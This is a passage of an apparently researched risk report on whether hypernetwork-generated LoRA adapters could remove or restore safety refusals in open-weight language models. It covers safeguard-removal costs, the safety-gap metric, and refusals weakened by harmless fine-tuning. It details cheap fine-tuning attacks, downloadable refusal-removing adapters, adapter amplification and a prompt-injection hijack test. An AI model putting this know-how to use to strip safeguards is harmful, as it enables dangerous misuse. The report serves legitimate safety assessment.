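| Context distillation, 20 questions | 50.6% | 129 seconds |
| Context distillation, 50 questions | 60.1% | 312 seconds |
| Context distillation, 100 questions | 65.0% | 631 seconds |
| Context distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 9 seconds |

The last row is a theoretical ceiling, because a user would not know the test question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary distillation would outperform their generator if given hundreds or thousands of practice questions. Doc-to-LoRA's advantage is therefore speed, and a user willing to wait could probably get a better adapter through distillation.

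The generator also worked on documents much longer than those in its training data. The longest training text had 2,344 tokens, and the test documents had up to 32,000. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where a question requires combining several facts, the generator reached 85.7% of the score achieved with the document in the prompt and took 0.2 seconds. Distillation with 25 questions reached 74.5% and took nearly eight minutes. In a simpler test, a separately trained version had to recall a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. It was almost always right up to about 40,000 tokens, five times what Gemma 2 2B can normally process at once.

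Results varied with the type of question. On ROPES, which asks readers to apply background information to a new situation, the generator reached about 91% of the score obtained with the text in the prompt. On DROP, which requires operations such as counting and adding, it reached about 66% of the corresponding score.

In one experiment, Charakorn and colleagues reversed the usual roles of question and document by turning the question into an adapter and giving the model only the passage. The answers contained 59% of the correct words, compared with 19% with no passage, but only about 4% of the words in the answers were correct because the model wrote at length around the answer. The generator had never been trained on questions as input, yet it crudely conveyed some of what the user wanted. A generator trained on documents might handle instructions about behaviour similarly.

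### Facts that contradict pretraining

Most of these tests use questions about information that the base model lacks. An adapter that removes refusals must instead override what the model learned in safety fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from tests with documents that contradict well-known facts.

*The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) tested the published Doc-to-LoRA generators on 489 questions. Some were about invented companies and people, and 194 were about documents that contradicted real facts, such as one saying that the capital of the United Kingdom had moved from London to Birmingham. With Gemma 2 2B, the adapted model correctly answered 96.7% of the questions about invented subjects. When the document contradicted a real fact, the model gave the document's answer to 57.8% of questions about lightly established facts, 55.7% for moderately established ones, and 46.4%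 for the most firmly established, such as the capitals of major countries.

Cheng and colleagues explain the failures as a matter of magnitude. Before choosing a word, a language model gives each candidate a score called a logit. Let ℓ(old) and ℓ(new) be the base model's logits for the answer it learned in pretraining and the answer in the document. The pretrained margin is

Δ_prior = ℓ(old) − ℓ(new)

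The adapter changes both logits, by amounts δ(old) and δ(new). Its own margin is

Δ_adapter = δ(new) − δ(old)

The model gives the document's answer when Δ_adapter > Δ_prior.

Suppose the pretrained margin for London over Birmingham is 5. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, the base model assigns London e⁵, or about 148, times the probability of Birmingham. An adapter with a margin of 3 for Birmingham reduces the difference to 2, so London is still about 7 times as likely and remains the model's answer. If the pretrained margin had been 2, the same adapter would have made Birmingham nearly 3 times as likely as London.

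According to Cheng and colleagues, the adapter's margin is roughly the same for every document. The generator's training documents did not contradict the base model, so it never learned to produce a larger margin against firmly established facts. The pretrained margin grows with the logarithm of how often a fact appeared in the pretraining data. For sufficiently common facts, it will therefore exceed the adapter's margin, even when the generator has interpreted the document correctly.

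Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When the researchers sorted the 194 questions by how strongly Gemma favoured the original fact, accuracy fell from 68% in the weakest group to 16% in the strongest. But with Mistral 7B, accuracy stayed between 55% and 59% in the three weaker groups and dropped to 19% in the strongest, which contained only 16 questions. The margins of error for Gemma's results on lightly and firmly established facts also overlap.

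Amplifying the adapters gives better evidence, because it should help if a generator produced the right correction at too low a strength, but not if the correction was wrong. Cheng and colleagues amplified the generated adapters in the layers where they were already largest, without retraining. With Gemma, this raised accuracy on the firmest facts from 46.4% to 60.9%. Accuracy reached 71.0% when they amplified more strongly but only for questions that the base model answered confidently. The adapters for Qwen 4B were about a quarter as large as Gemma's, and the model gave the document's answer to only 35.6% of all conflict questions. A correspondingly stronger boost raised this to 74.7%.

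Amplification can worsen answers to unrelated questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemma scored 31.5% without an adapter, 28.0% with an ordinary generated adapter for an unrelated document, and 20.2% with the confidence-based boost. Mistral's score did not fall. The researchers avoided the drop in Gemma's score by bypassing the adapter whenever a question shared no significant words with the document.

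Cheng and colleagues tested only facts, so it is conjecture that a generated adapter would also be too weak to override refusals. They link resistance to how often a fact appears in pretraining, but a model learns most of its refusals later, in a much shorter phase of training. A refusal also has to cover requests worded in countless ways, whereas a conflict over a fact is between two specific answers. A model might favor refusing by a larger or smaller margin than it favors the right answer about a well-known capital. If the account did apply to refusals, it would not be very reassuring, because the adapter would fail for lack of strength, which a user can adjust.

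### When the prompt and the adapter disagree

A user's prompt can also contradict the adapter. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) set up three-way conflicts using the generator from *SHINE* and the base model Qwen3-8B. They chose facts that the model already answered correctly, wrote two false versions of each, and put one in the prompt and the other in the generated adapter.

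Across 3,268 examples, the model gave the prompt's answer 57.1% of the time, the adapter's 27.2% and its original answer 8.8%. The remaining answers matched none of the three. To check whether the statements in the prompts were simply more plausible, the researchers swapped the two false statements between prompt and adapter. The model still followed the prompt in 71% of the examples where it had done so before. Whether a statement came from the prompt or the adapter therefore mattered more than its content.

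The original answer tended to survive where the base model had been most confident in it, as the magnitude account predicts. It survived in 8.8% of cases, but this rate is not comparable with the results of Cheng and colleagues because the prompt here also contradicted the original fact.

Zheng and colleagues also examined the model's activations and found that the adapter mainly adds a component orthogonal to the base model's activations, and hardly strengthens or weakens the existing ones. Adding this component to the base model's activations was enough to make the adapter's answer more likely. This is consistent with the adapter outweighing existing knowledge without removing it.

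If the prompt tends to override the adapter for behaviour as well as for facts, which is again uncertain, this would matter most to someone using a generator to restore safeguards, because users write the prompts and their text might override a generated safety adapter. It would be less of an obstacle to someone removing safeguards from their own copy of a model, because that person controls both the prompt and the adapter.

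Another weakness is that a generated adapter can supply a fact without enabling the model to combine it reliably with facts from other sources. Zheng and colleagues divided chains of two or three facts among the base model, the prompt and the adapter, and Qwen3-8B could not reliably connect them. It failed mainly when it had to combine the adapter's facts with those from either of the other sources. Cheng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Doc-to-LoRA. Their adapted Gemma model answered 68% of questions that required combining a fact from the document with one it already knew, compared with 96.7% of questions about the document's new facts alone.

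### Strengthening and combining skills

With adapters that *LatentSkill* generated from written skill instructions, Qwen3-8B completed 74.3% of the tasks in the seen part of ALFWorld, compared with 52.9% when the same instructions were in its prompt. With ordinary adapters, trained separately for each skill on recordings of a stronger model doing the tasks, it completed 45.7%.

This is an unusual case of a generator clearly outperforming ordinary adapters, but the ordinary adapters were trained on only 237 ALFWorld recordings, divided among five skills. The generator was trained on the same recordings after earlier training on about 171,000 skill documents from the web. Its training also included the skills used in the test. On a simulated online shop absent from the recordings, the generator scored 23.9 out of 100, compared with 10.3 for the unadapted model and 6.7 with the instructions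 in the prompt.

The researchers then varied the adapter's strength, where 0 means no adapter and 1 means the adapter as generated. In the seen part, success rose from 43.6% at 0 to a peak of 74.3% at 0.6, then fell to 22.9% at 1.2. In the unseen part, it peaked at 70.9% and fell to 8.2%. At slightly more than the generated strength, the agent did far worse than with no adapter. The main reported score for the seen part is the 74.3% peak, so it may be somewhat inflated if the researchers chose the strength using the same tasks.

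The best strength also differed between tasks. On three of the six kinds of chore, using 0.6 throughout the unseen part scored between 13 and 22 percentage points lower than the best setting for each. Cheng and colleagues improved their adapters by strengthening them, but these adapters worked best when weakened. Generated adapters don't come at a reliable strength, so a user has to test different strengths to find one that works well.

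People can also combine skills by adding their adapters together. *LatentSkill* added a skill for picking up objects to one for examining them under a lamp, and tested the combination on all 31 lamp tasks. With the lamp skill alone, the agent succeeded in 21. Simply adding the two adapters gave 20 successes, probably because both contained the same general advice and the sum counted it twice. The agent succeeded in 25 when *LatentSkill* instead split the skills into parts, generated an adapter for each part and included the shared parts only once. A gain of four on so few tasks is weak evidence, but it suggests that adding a second adapter can interfere with the first, even when the two seem compatible.

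Skills stored in adapters were harder to disrupt through the prompt than skills written in the prompt, but still vulnerable. When the researchers inserted text designed to hijack the agent's instructions, the agent's success rate in the seen part fell from 74.3% to 38.6% with the skill in an adapter, and from 52.9% to 8.6% with the skill in the prompt.

### The sizes of the models tested

All of these experiments used small base models:

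| Generator | Base models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-LoRA | Gemma 2, Mistral, Llama 3.1 | 2 to 8 billion |
| Drag-and-Drop LLMs | Qwen2.5 in several sizes | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma 2, Qwen3, Mistral | 2 to 7 billion |
| SHINE, as tested by Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3 | 8 billion |
| *LatentSkill* | Qwen3, Llama 3 | 8 billion |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 15 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and DeepSeek v4 Flash has about 35 times as many. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that generating weights for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters would require new architectures and algorithms. Internalizer has since produced document adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, so size alone no longer rules the approach out. But the results on unseen tasks, contradicted facts and agent skills all come from models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they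 give little indication of how these methods would perform on the open-weight models whose misuse would be most dangerous.

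## Measurements of how durable safety fine-tuning is

The marginal effect of weight generators depends on how cheaply people could already remove refusals. Researchers began measuring this before Text-to-LoRA and have repeatedly found that ordinary fine-tuning can remove them at low cost.

### The price of removing refusals

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B in 2023 for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers did the same to a smaller Llama model and to a closed model through its owner's fine-tuning service.

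The dollar cost of removing safeguards depends on model size and chip prices, so researchers often count training steps instead, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning aimed at undoing safeguards has consistently succeeded within dozens of steps, even against the best safety fine-tuning and unlearning methods. Tamper-resistant training has raised the number of steps needed to several hundred in independent tests.

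Thousands of fine-tuning steps cost tens of dollars, so requiring more steps to remove a model's refusals is not necessarily much of a barrier. A developer could make removal take a hundred times as many steps, and a hobbyist could still afford it.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes tests of 21 popular open-weight language models by a team from the university, the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI and other institutions. The team was able to modify all 21 to get past their safeguards. This is evidence that the weakness is widespread, but some models may have taken much more work than others.

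Casper and colleagues mention tokens, steps, computing and effort as possible measures of what an attack requires, but researchers have not settled on one. Of these, effort is the one a weight generator could most plausibly reduce, but it is hard to quantify.

### The safety gap

How hard it is to remove a model's refusals matters little if the model has no dangerous knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI therefore devised a way to estimate the "safety gap", which is what a person gains by removing the refusals, and measured it in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025).

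Ideally, they would have put realistic dangerous questions to each model and compared its answers with those of experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself have been dangerous. They instead measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied the results:

E = a × c

Here a is the model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Its questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The other factor, c, is the share of openly dangerous requests with which the model complies, as judged by another language model. If a′ and c′ are the same quantities after someone has removed the safeguards, then

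safety gap = a′c′ − ac

The main case study covered biology questions and five Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that safety training had left the models' knowledge in place. With a′ roughly equal to a, the gap simplifies to

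safety gap ≈ a(c′ − c)

Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If removing the safeguards raised compliance from 4% to 90% in both, the gap would be about 0.47 for the smallest model (0.55 × 0.86) and about 0.73 for the largest (0.85 × 0.86).

These figures probably understate the difference in knowledge between the smallest and largest models, because each question has four options and random guessing would get about 25% right. Corrected for guessing, the smallest model scores (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 40%, and the largest scores 80%.

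Before the researchers removed the safeguards, E was below 0.05 for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more readily. A developer who tested the models only with their safeguards intact would therefore have seen little difference in risk between most of them. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

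This is why the gap matters more than the exact price of removal. Dombrowski and colleagues needed relatively little computing at every model size, and the difference between $20 and $200 is unlikely to stop someone planning serious harm. What that person can do with the modified model depends on the knowledge it contains, which grows with each generation of larger models. Larger models are somewhat harder to modify, however. The 405-billion-parameter model was too large for the toolkit to modify on the researchers' eight-GPU server, so they had to write separate code for a compressed version.

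The simplified formula also indicates what could narrow the gap. Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowers c, but an attacker can reverse that. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a high c′ harder to reach. The remaining option is to lower a by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering whole scientific domains out of the training data can produce more durable safeguards, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses, does not. Even a model that never learned about biological threats could answer questions about them if its prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. A document generator might supply the same text through the weights, but a user can already put that text in the prompt.

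Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product would overstate a model's capability if the model did well on harmless exam questions but gave useless answers to dangerous requests. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, they also warn that the estimate may be too low because their small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do. They found the same growth with size in the Qwen 2.5 family, but two families are not enough to establish a general rule.

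Fine-tuning the models to remove their safeguards also typically lowered the scores of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models. A second method of removing safeguards, which required no training, left quality almost unchanged. A generated adapter that removed refusals would have to compete with both methods.

### Safety lost by accident

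Researchers disagree considerably about how much harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that gave almost no unsafe answers to harmful requests and fine-tuned them on a small amount of harmless data. In the worst case, the rate of unsafe answers rose to 85.7%. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer checking the model's ordinary abilities could easily have missed the problem.

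In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters on four tasks, using 9,000 examples for each, and tested the results on three sets of harmful requests. The rate of unsafe answers rose by 7.70 percentage points on average, but results varied widely. On one set, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 38.1% to 56.4% after it learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, while GLM-4-9B's rate fell from 20.8% to 18.6% after it learned to sort news articles by topic.

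Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that much of this research uses arbitrary training settings. They instead compared the safety of the versions that performed their task best, because a developer would normally keep those. Their study, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, covered four models and five harmless datasets. They trained LoRA adapters in four configurations and tested the model after each of five passes through the data, which produced 400 versions in all. They gave each version 1,840 harmful requests from four collections and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the answers.

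The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful, before fine-tuning and in the version most accurate at its task. It covers the two tasks that had checkable answers and required the model to write out its reasoning.

| Model | Before | After school mathematics | After science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
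| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Three of the four models changed by less than two points, which is close to what chance could produce with 1,840 requests. Qwen3 4B, which had been by far the least safe, became much safer.

Two other tasks required only a letter or a yes-or-no answer. Training on one of them, a set of multiple-choice science questions, led to far higher harmful rates of 48.7% for Qwen3 4B and 35.8% for Qwen3 8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers and found that the models had often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, as if these were exam questions too. Llama Guard had classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter hardly helps anyone do harm.

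The same problem may have inflated the average in *SafeGene*, because the answers in all four of its tasks are short labels. The size of any inflation is hard to estimate, because Wang and colleagues used a different classifier and checked it against a second judge for only one of their models.

The results also depended on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a second judge that measured compliance instead of harm. It flagged more answers, since a model can respond to a harmful request with safe general information. For the smallest model, safety sometimes improved by one judge's scores and worsened by the other's.

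How far training had progressed may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally declined in the first pass or two through the data and recovered later, for reasons they could not identify. Guo and colleagues, who report the worst losses, trained on very little data. But they also found that LoRA adapters gave some protection in small training runs and less in larger ones, which is nearly the opposite pattern. *CSULoRA* (2026), which presents a method for making adapters safer, reports that the damage to safety from fine-tuning on harmless data was inconsistent across datasets and settings.

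Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset can therefore accidentally ruin a model's refusals, but it doesn't always. A developer can't assume either outcome, and a single safety score may not be enough to tell which one occurred.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes several proposed explanations for why later training can weaken a model's refusals, and more than one may be right. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A refusal tends to open with a stock phrase, and the rest follows from it. If later training makes a different opening more likely, little else in the model's training would steer it back towards refusing.

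Another explanation, called elasticity, is that pretraining establishes a model's behaviour more firmly than safety fine-tuning does because it uses far more text. Further training therefore tends to pull the model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

Other researchers locate the weakness in how the model stores refusals, which seem to depend on a small number of neurons, layers or directions in weight space. Guo and colleagues tested a version of this idea using Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weights would alter the probability of a given answer. For each block of weights, they calculated the sensitivity in different directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from the largest down. They then asked how much of the total over the top 64 directions came from the largest alone:

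R(1) = (sum of λ₁ over all blocks) / (sum of λ₁ + … + λ₆₄ over all blocks)

In the baseline model, the strongest direction of each block accounted for almost half of the measured sensitivity for refusals (R(1) = 0.491) and just over a quarter for answers to science questions (R(1) = 0.271). After harmless fine-tuning, the model's refusals became about 11 times as sensitive to changes in part of the last layer, while its science answers became only 1.2 times as sensitive.

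Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes a harmful request after fine-tuning, but no longer reliably turns that recognition into a refusal. To check this, they calculated a margin at each layer:

m = (highest logit of any refusal word) − (highest logit of any compliance word)

In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive near the output, which favours refusing. After harmless fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and further. *The Override Gap* gives a similar account of contradicted facts, in which an adapter can outweigh what a model learned earlier without erasing it.

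The ease of repair supports this interpretation. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights. However, one would also expect the second result if safety training mainly affected the first words of an answer, so it does not favour either explanation. Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between the original and fine-tuned models and found the strongest effect at the final layer. The test itself produces some of that effect, because only the output step comes after the final layer.

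If refusals depend on a few directions, an adapter's low rank does not by itself protect safety fine-tuning, because even a rank-8 correction can change several directions in every matrix it modifies. A particular adapter may still not change the directions that refusals depend on.

### Harmless adapters from a generator

No published study appears to have measured whether harmless generated adapters weaken refusals. Charakorn and colleagues list limitations of Doc-to-LoRA in cost, transfer to new base models and answer quality, but none in safety.

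Doc-to-LoRA may damage safety fine-tuning less than ordinary fine-tuning does. It learns to imitate the base model's own answers, including its manner of answering, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often uses text written by other people or models. Its adapters are also low-rank, which gave some protection in the small training runs of Guo and colleagues.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Adapters made from irrelevant text worsened the model's answers, and a request the model should refuse is usually unrelated to the document in the adapter. Text-to-LoRA could have a different problem. Its end-to-end training rewards correct answers to benchmark tasks, so it might pick up the same narrow habits that led the Qwen models to answer harmful requests with a single letter.

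Results for ordinary adapters can't show whether generated adapters weaken safety, because generated adapters for different documents have many directions in common, while ordinary fine-tuning seems to vary more from one dataset to the next. If the shared directions overlapped with the ones that control refusals, nearly every adapter from a generator would weaken safety; otherwise, nearly all might be harmless.

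In a fairly simple experiment, a researcher could generate adapters from many harmless documents, train ordinary adapters on the same documents, and give the same harmful requests to the base model with each adapter and with none. The work of Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggests using several collections of requests and more than one judge, and checking that answers make sense before counting them as unsafe. Varying the strength of the adapters would also be useful, since users already have reason to adjust it. The Doc-to-LoRA generators are public and fast, so most of the work would be in judging the answers.

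## Arguments about cost and reach

Even if a generated adapter could remove refusals, people might have little reason to use one, because ordinary fine-tuning is already cheap and a generator must be meta-trained before it can produce anything. A generator's reach, meaning the behaviours it can produce at all, may also be limited by what it was trained to imitate. Researchers have published the costs and training objectives of several generators but have not applied either to the removal of safeguards, so the calculations and inferences about misuse below extend their work.

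### The break-even point

Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes the principle behind both systems as cost amortization. The developer pays for meta-training once, and each adapter then takes one inexpensive forward pass.

Let M be the cost of meta-training, g the cost of generating one adapter, and f the cost of training one ordinary adapter. Someone who wants N different changes to a model pays Nf with ordinary fine-tuning and M + Ng with a generator. The generator's cost per change is

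M/N + g

If g is smaller than f, the generator is cheaper overall when

N > M/(f − g)

To illustrate the formula with assumed figures, suppose meta-training costs 500 units, an ordinary adapter costs 1 and a generated one costs 0.01. The threshold is 500/0.99, or about 505.05, so the generator becomes cheaper at 506 changes. Including meta-training, the generator's average cost per change is 50.01 units for 10 changes and 0.06 for 10,000.

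N is the number of different changes, regardless of how many people use each one. An adapter is a file, so once someone has made it, a thousand people can use it by downloading copies.

The formula also assumes that both kinds of adapter work equally well. If the generated adapter is worse, the user may need ordinary fine-tuning anyway, and the money spent on meta-training is wasted.

### Break-even points from published costs

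*Code2LoRA* (Hotsko, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that turns a software repository into an adapter, which helps a small coding model complete the repository's tests. Meta-training the generator took about 17 hours on one H100 chip. Training ordinary adapters for 409 repositories on the same hardware took about 41 hours, or 0.1 hours each. If generating an adapter took no time, the generator would save time overall after about 170 repositories. Quality was similar, with 66.2% of completions correct for the generator and 64.0% for the ordinary adapters.

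Generation isn't quite free, however. The forward pass takes under 10 milliseconds, but the system first has to summarize the repository. Hotsko and colleagues timed this for a second version of the generator, which follows a repository's history and took about 24 hours to train. Building the summary from scratch took between 34 and 257 seconds. If an ordinary adapter again takes 0.1 hours, the break-even point is about 265 repositories at the faster speed and 840 at the slower one. (The chip is almost idle during this step, so someone who counted only the time it spends computing would get a figure near 240.)

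Charakorn and colleagues needed about 960 chip-hours to meta-train Doc-to-LoRA, and their timings for ordinary context distillation give a value for f. By contrast, *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) describes a proof of concept with very small models, each trained to perform one kind of puzzle transformation. Training a generator took about 24 minutes, while training a model directly took 3 to 9 minutes.

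The last column below is calculated from these figures and leaves out the cost of preparing training data.

| Generator | Meta-training | One change by ordinary training | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle models, *On-the-fly Weight Generation* | 24 minutes | 3 to 9 minutes | about 3 to 8 changes |
| Code repositories, Hotsko and colleagues | 17 hours | 0.1 hours | about 170 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, compared with distillation on 100 questions | 960 hours | 631 seconds | about 5,500 |
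| Doc-to-LoRA, compared with distillation on 20 questions | 960 hours | 129 seconds | about 26,800 |

The Doc-to-LoRA rows are biased against the generator, because ordinary distillation produced worse adapters in both cases. Distillation time rose roughly in proportion to the number of questions. A thousand questions might therefore take 6,300 seconds, which would lower the break-even point to about 550 documents. However, the base model had to answer about 101 million practice questions before meta-training, and M should include that work too.

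The value of f, the chip-hours needed to fine-tune one adapter, matters just as much. Liang and colleagues write that adapting a model with only 0.5 billion parameters takes four A100 chips half a day, or 48 chip-hours. Hotsko and colleagues needed 0.1 hours for a model three times as large, though they used a faster chip and little data. A generator that required 960 chip-hours would break even after about 20 adapters at the higher figure and 9,600 at the lower one. Fine-tuning can remove refusals in minutes, which is near the lower figure, where a generator is hardest to justify.

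Reconstruction training has a further cost, because the generator learns from finished adapters. If its developers train K adapters for the purpose and then spend T on the generator itself, M = Kf + T, and the condition becomes

N > (Kf + T)/(f − g)

The right-hand side is always larger than K. A generator trained on 400 purpose-made adapters therefore can't recover its cost until people want more than 400 new ones. The calculation changes if the adapters already exist for other reasons, since the developers then spend nothing on making them.

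M also depends on how good the generator has to be. Hotsko and colleagues' generator completed 57.7% of tests correctly in unseen repositories after training on only 10 repositories, and 63.8% after training on 409. Most of the improvement came in the first 200, so someone who accepted a cruder generator could reduce M considerably. But meta-training can fail outright. When Hotsko and colleagues trained a generator of the Text-to-LoRA design with the same data and budget, it reached 45.8%, compared with 45.7% for the model without an adapter.

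### One change copied, or many changes made

Making a model comply with harmful requests in general takes one change. At the assumed prices, that change costs 1 unit by ordinary fine-tuning and 500.01 units with a new generator. The number of changes, N, does not grow with the number of harmful topics, because a model that has stopped refusing in general will answer requests about many of them.

Once someone has removed a model's refusals, other people can copy the change. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), a paper on restoring safety, tested 14 adapters downloaded from the public Hugging Face Hub, five of which were made specifically to remove refusals. A person who wants only that can download such an adapter, and using a generator would hardly be cheaper or easier.

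A single shared adapter can work well even when needs differ somewhat. Hotsko and colleagues tested their systems on 92 repositories created after they had collected their training data. One adapter trained on all the earlier repositories completed 72.3% of tests correctly, compared with 72.2% for the basic generator, which made a separate adapter for each repository, and 74.1% for the version that follows a repository's history. The value of separate adapters depends heavily on the test, however. On the main set of unseen repositories, the basic generator beat a single shared adapter by 16 points.

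If the wanted changes are known in advance, a library of ordinary adapters is another alternative. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Compress then Serve*, trained more than 1,000 adapters for Mistral 7B, one per task, and compressed them together. They approximated each correction as

BᵢAᵢ ≈ UΣᵢVᵀ

where all the adapters in a group share the matrices U and V, and only the small matrix Σᵢ differs between them. A server holding over 1,000 compressed adapters processed requests at 80% of the rate it managed with a single one. (The speed test used random adapters, but the researchers checked separately that compression preserved the performance of real ones.)

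At the assumed prices, a library of 1,000 adapters costs 1,000 units, and a generator that produces the same number costs 510. The generator saves only about half, and each adapter in the library has been trained directly on its task. Storage makes little difference, because either would fit on an ordinary memory stick. In the *Code2LoRA* experiments, 1,000 ordinary adapters would take up about 37 gigabytes and the generator 679 megabytes.

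A generator has a clearer advantage when people want many changes that nobody can list beforehand. Personalization is one case, because each user needs a different adapter and new users keep arriving. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) found that generated adapters scored best or nearly best on word overlap in almost all its comparisons. Imitating the writing of thousands of particular people would be a misuse with the same structure.

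Even then, a person whose model no longer refuses can paste samples of someone's writing into the prompt instead of using the generator. With an adapter, the model doesn't have to process that text with every request, but the saving may be small. When Hotsko and colleagues doubled the input from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, a request took 48% longer if the answer had 8 tokens, and only 9% longer if it had 64. The adapter's advantage is greatest for very long texts that a model will use many times, or for behaviours that a prompt does not reliably produce.

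The comparison also changes for a novice, whose first ordinary adapter takes f + s, where s is the effort of learning to prepare data and choose settings. If s is 20 units, again an assumed figure, that adapter takes 21 units, compared with 0.01 for one from a generator that somebody else has built.

Generators may also reduce the risk of getting a useless adapter. When Hotsko and colleagues trained a separate ordinary adapter for each repository, 10.5% of the adapters performed worse than no adapter, mostly because there was too little data. For generated adapters, the proportion was 1.3%. A novice with few examples would be especially likely to train an adapter that makes the model worse.

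But the novice needs this help only for a behaviour that nobody has already published as an adapter or a modified model.

### Paying again for each base model

Because an adapter fits only one base model, people have to remake both fine-tuned and generated adapters when a new model comes out. At the assumed prices, removing refusals from ten successive models costs 10 units with ordinary fine-tuning and 5,000.1 units with a new generator trained for each model.

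A generator also has to recoup its cost before people move to a newer model. If a base model stays in use for a year, reaching the assumed threshold of 506 changes requires about 43 different changes a month. A company with many customers could easily reach that rate, but a person who wants a few harmful behaviours would not.

Generators that can move between models reduce this disadvantage. Suppose a shared core costs S to train, refitting it to each base model costs R, and people use it on K base models. The number of changes needed for each model is then

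N > (S/K + R)/(f − g)

If we assume S = 500, R = 50 and K = 10, the threshold falls from 506 changes per model to 102. As K grows, the shared core becomes a negligible part of the cost, but R does not shrink, so with these figures the threshold cannot fall below 51. R was about 4,600 chip-hours in the one published transfer to a very large model, that of Internalizer to DeepSeek v4 Flash.

M also tends to rise with the size of the base model, because the generator's size depends on the model's dimensions, as *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also reports. f rises with model size too, so the break-even point may not move much. But the upfront investment is still larger, which could matter to a small group with limited hardware.

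### Refusals inherited from the teacher

Under context distillation, the generator learns to imitate the base model, including any refusals that come from safety fine-tuning. If a text in the prompt would not make the model answer a harmful request, an adapter generated from the same text should not do so either.

Charakorn and colleagues do not discuss refusals, but they do treat the base model with the text in its prompt as the upper bound on performance. The inference about refusals follows from their objective, and a standard inequality makes it more precise. Let ρ be the probability that the teacher refuses a request with the text in its prompt, and s′ the probability that the adapted model refuses it without the text. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their complete answers to that request, then

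|ρ − s′| ≤ √(D/2)

If D is 0.02, the teacher's and student's refusal probabilities differ by at most 0.1, so if the teacher refuses 95% of the time, the student would refuse at least 85% of the time. If D is 0, their refusal rates are identical.

Meta-training makes D small only on average, and only for questions like those in the training set. Doc-to-LoRA's training questions were about educational web pages and short reading passages. The objective does not guarantee a small D for a harmful request unrelated to the document.

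A distilled generator can perform much worse than its teacher when given irrelevant text. In one version of their test, Charakorn and colleagues replaced each SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant". The teacher, which was the base model with that sentence in its prompt, scored 20.1%. A perfect imitation would have matched that score, but the base model with the generated adapter scored 9.6%. An adapter from ordinary context distillation on the same sentence scored 21.1%, so the generator caused the drop, rather than storing the sentence in weights. Whether refusals would suffer in the same way is unknown, but the experiment shows that a distilled generator does not always preserve everything its teacher does.

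The teacher also need not be the original safety-tuned model. In the personalization paper, the teacher had its own adapter, trained to make use of examples in the prompt. If a teacher no longer refused, the generator would not learn refusals from it. But anyone who had such a teacher would already have an unsafe model, so the generator would only be useful for producing further variations.

Prompting also sets only an approximate ceiling on an adapter's performance. On MultiFieldQA, a set of questions about long documents, direct distillation on the test question reached 104% of the score obtained by putting the document, shortened to fit, in the prompt. On that benchmark and one other, the base model did slightly better with both the adapter and the text than with the text alone. A user can also strengthen an adapter beyond what the generator produced, in which case the argument about imitation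 no longer applies.

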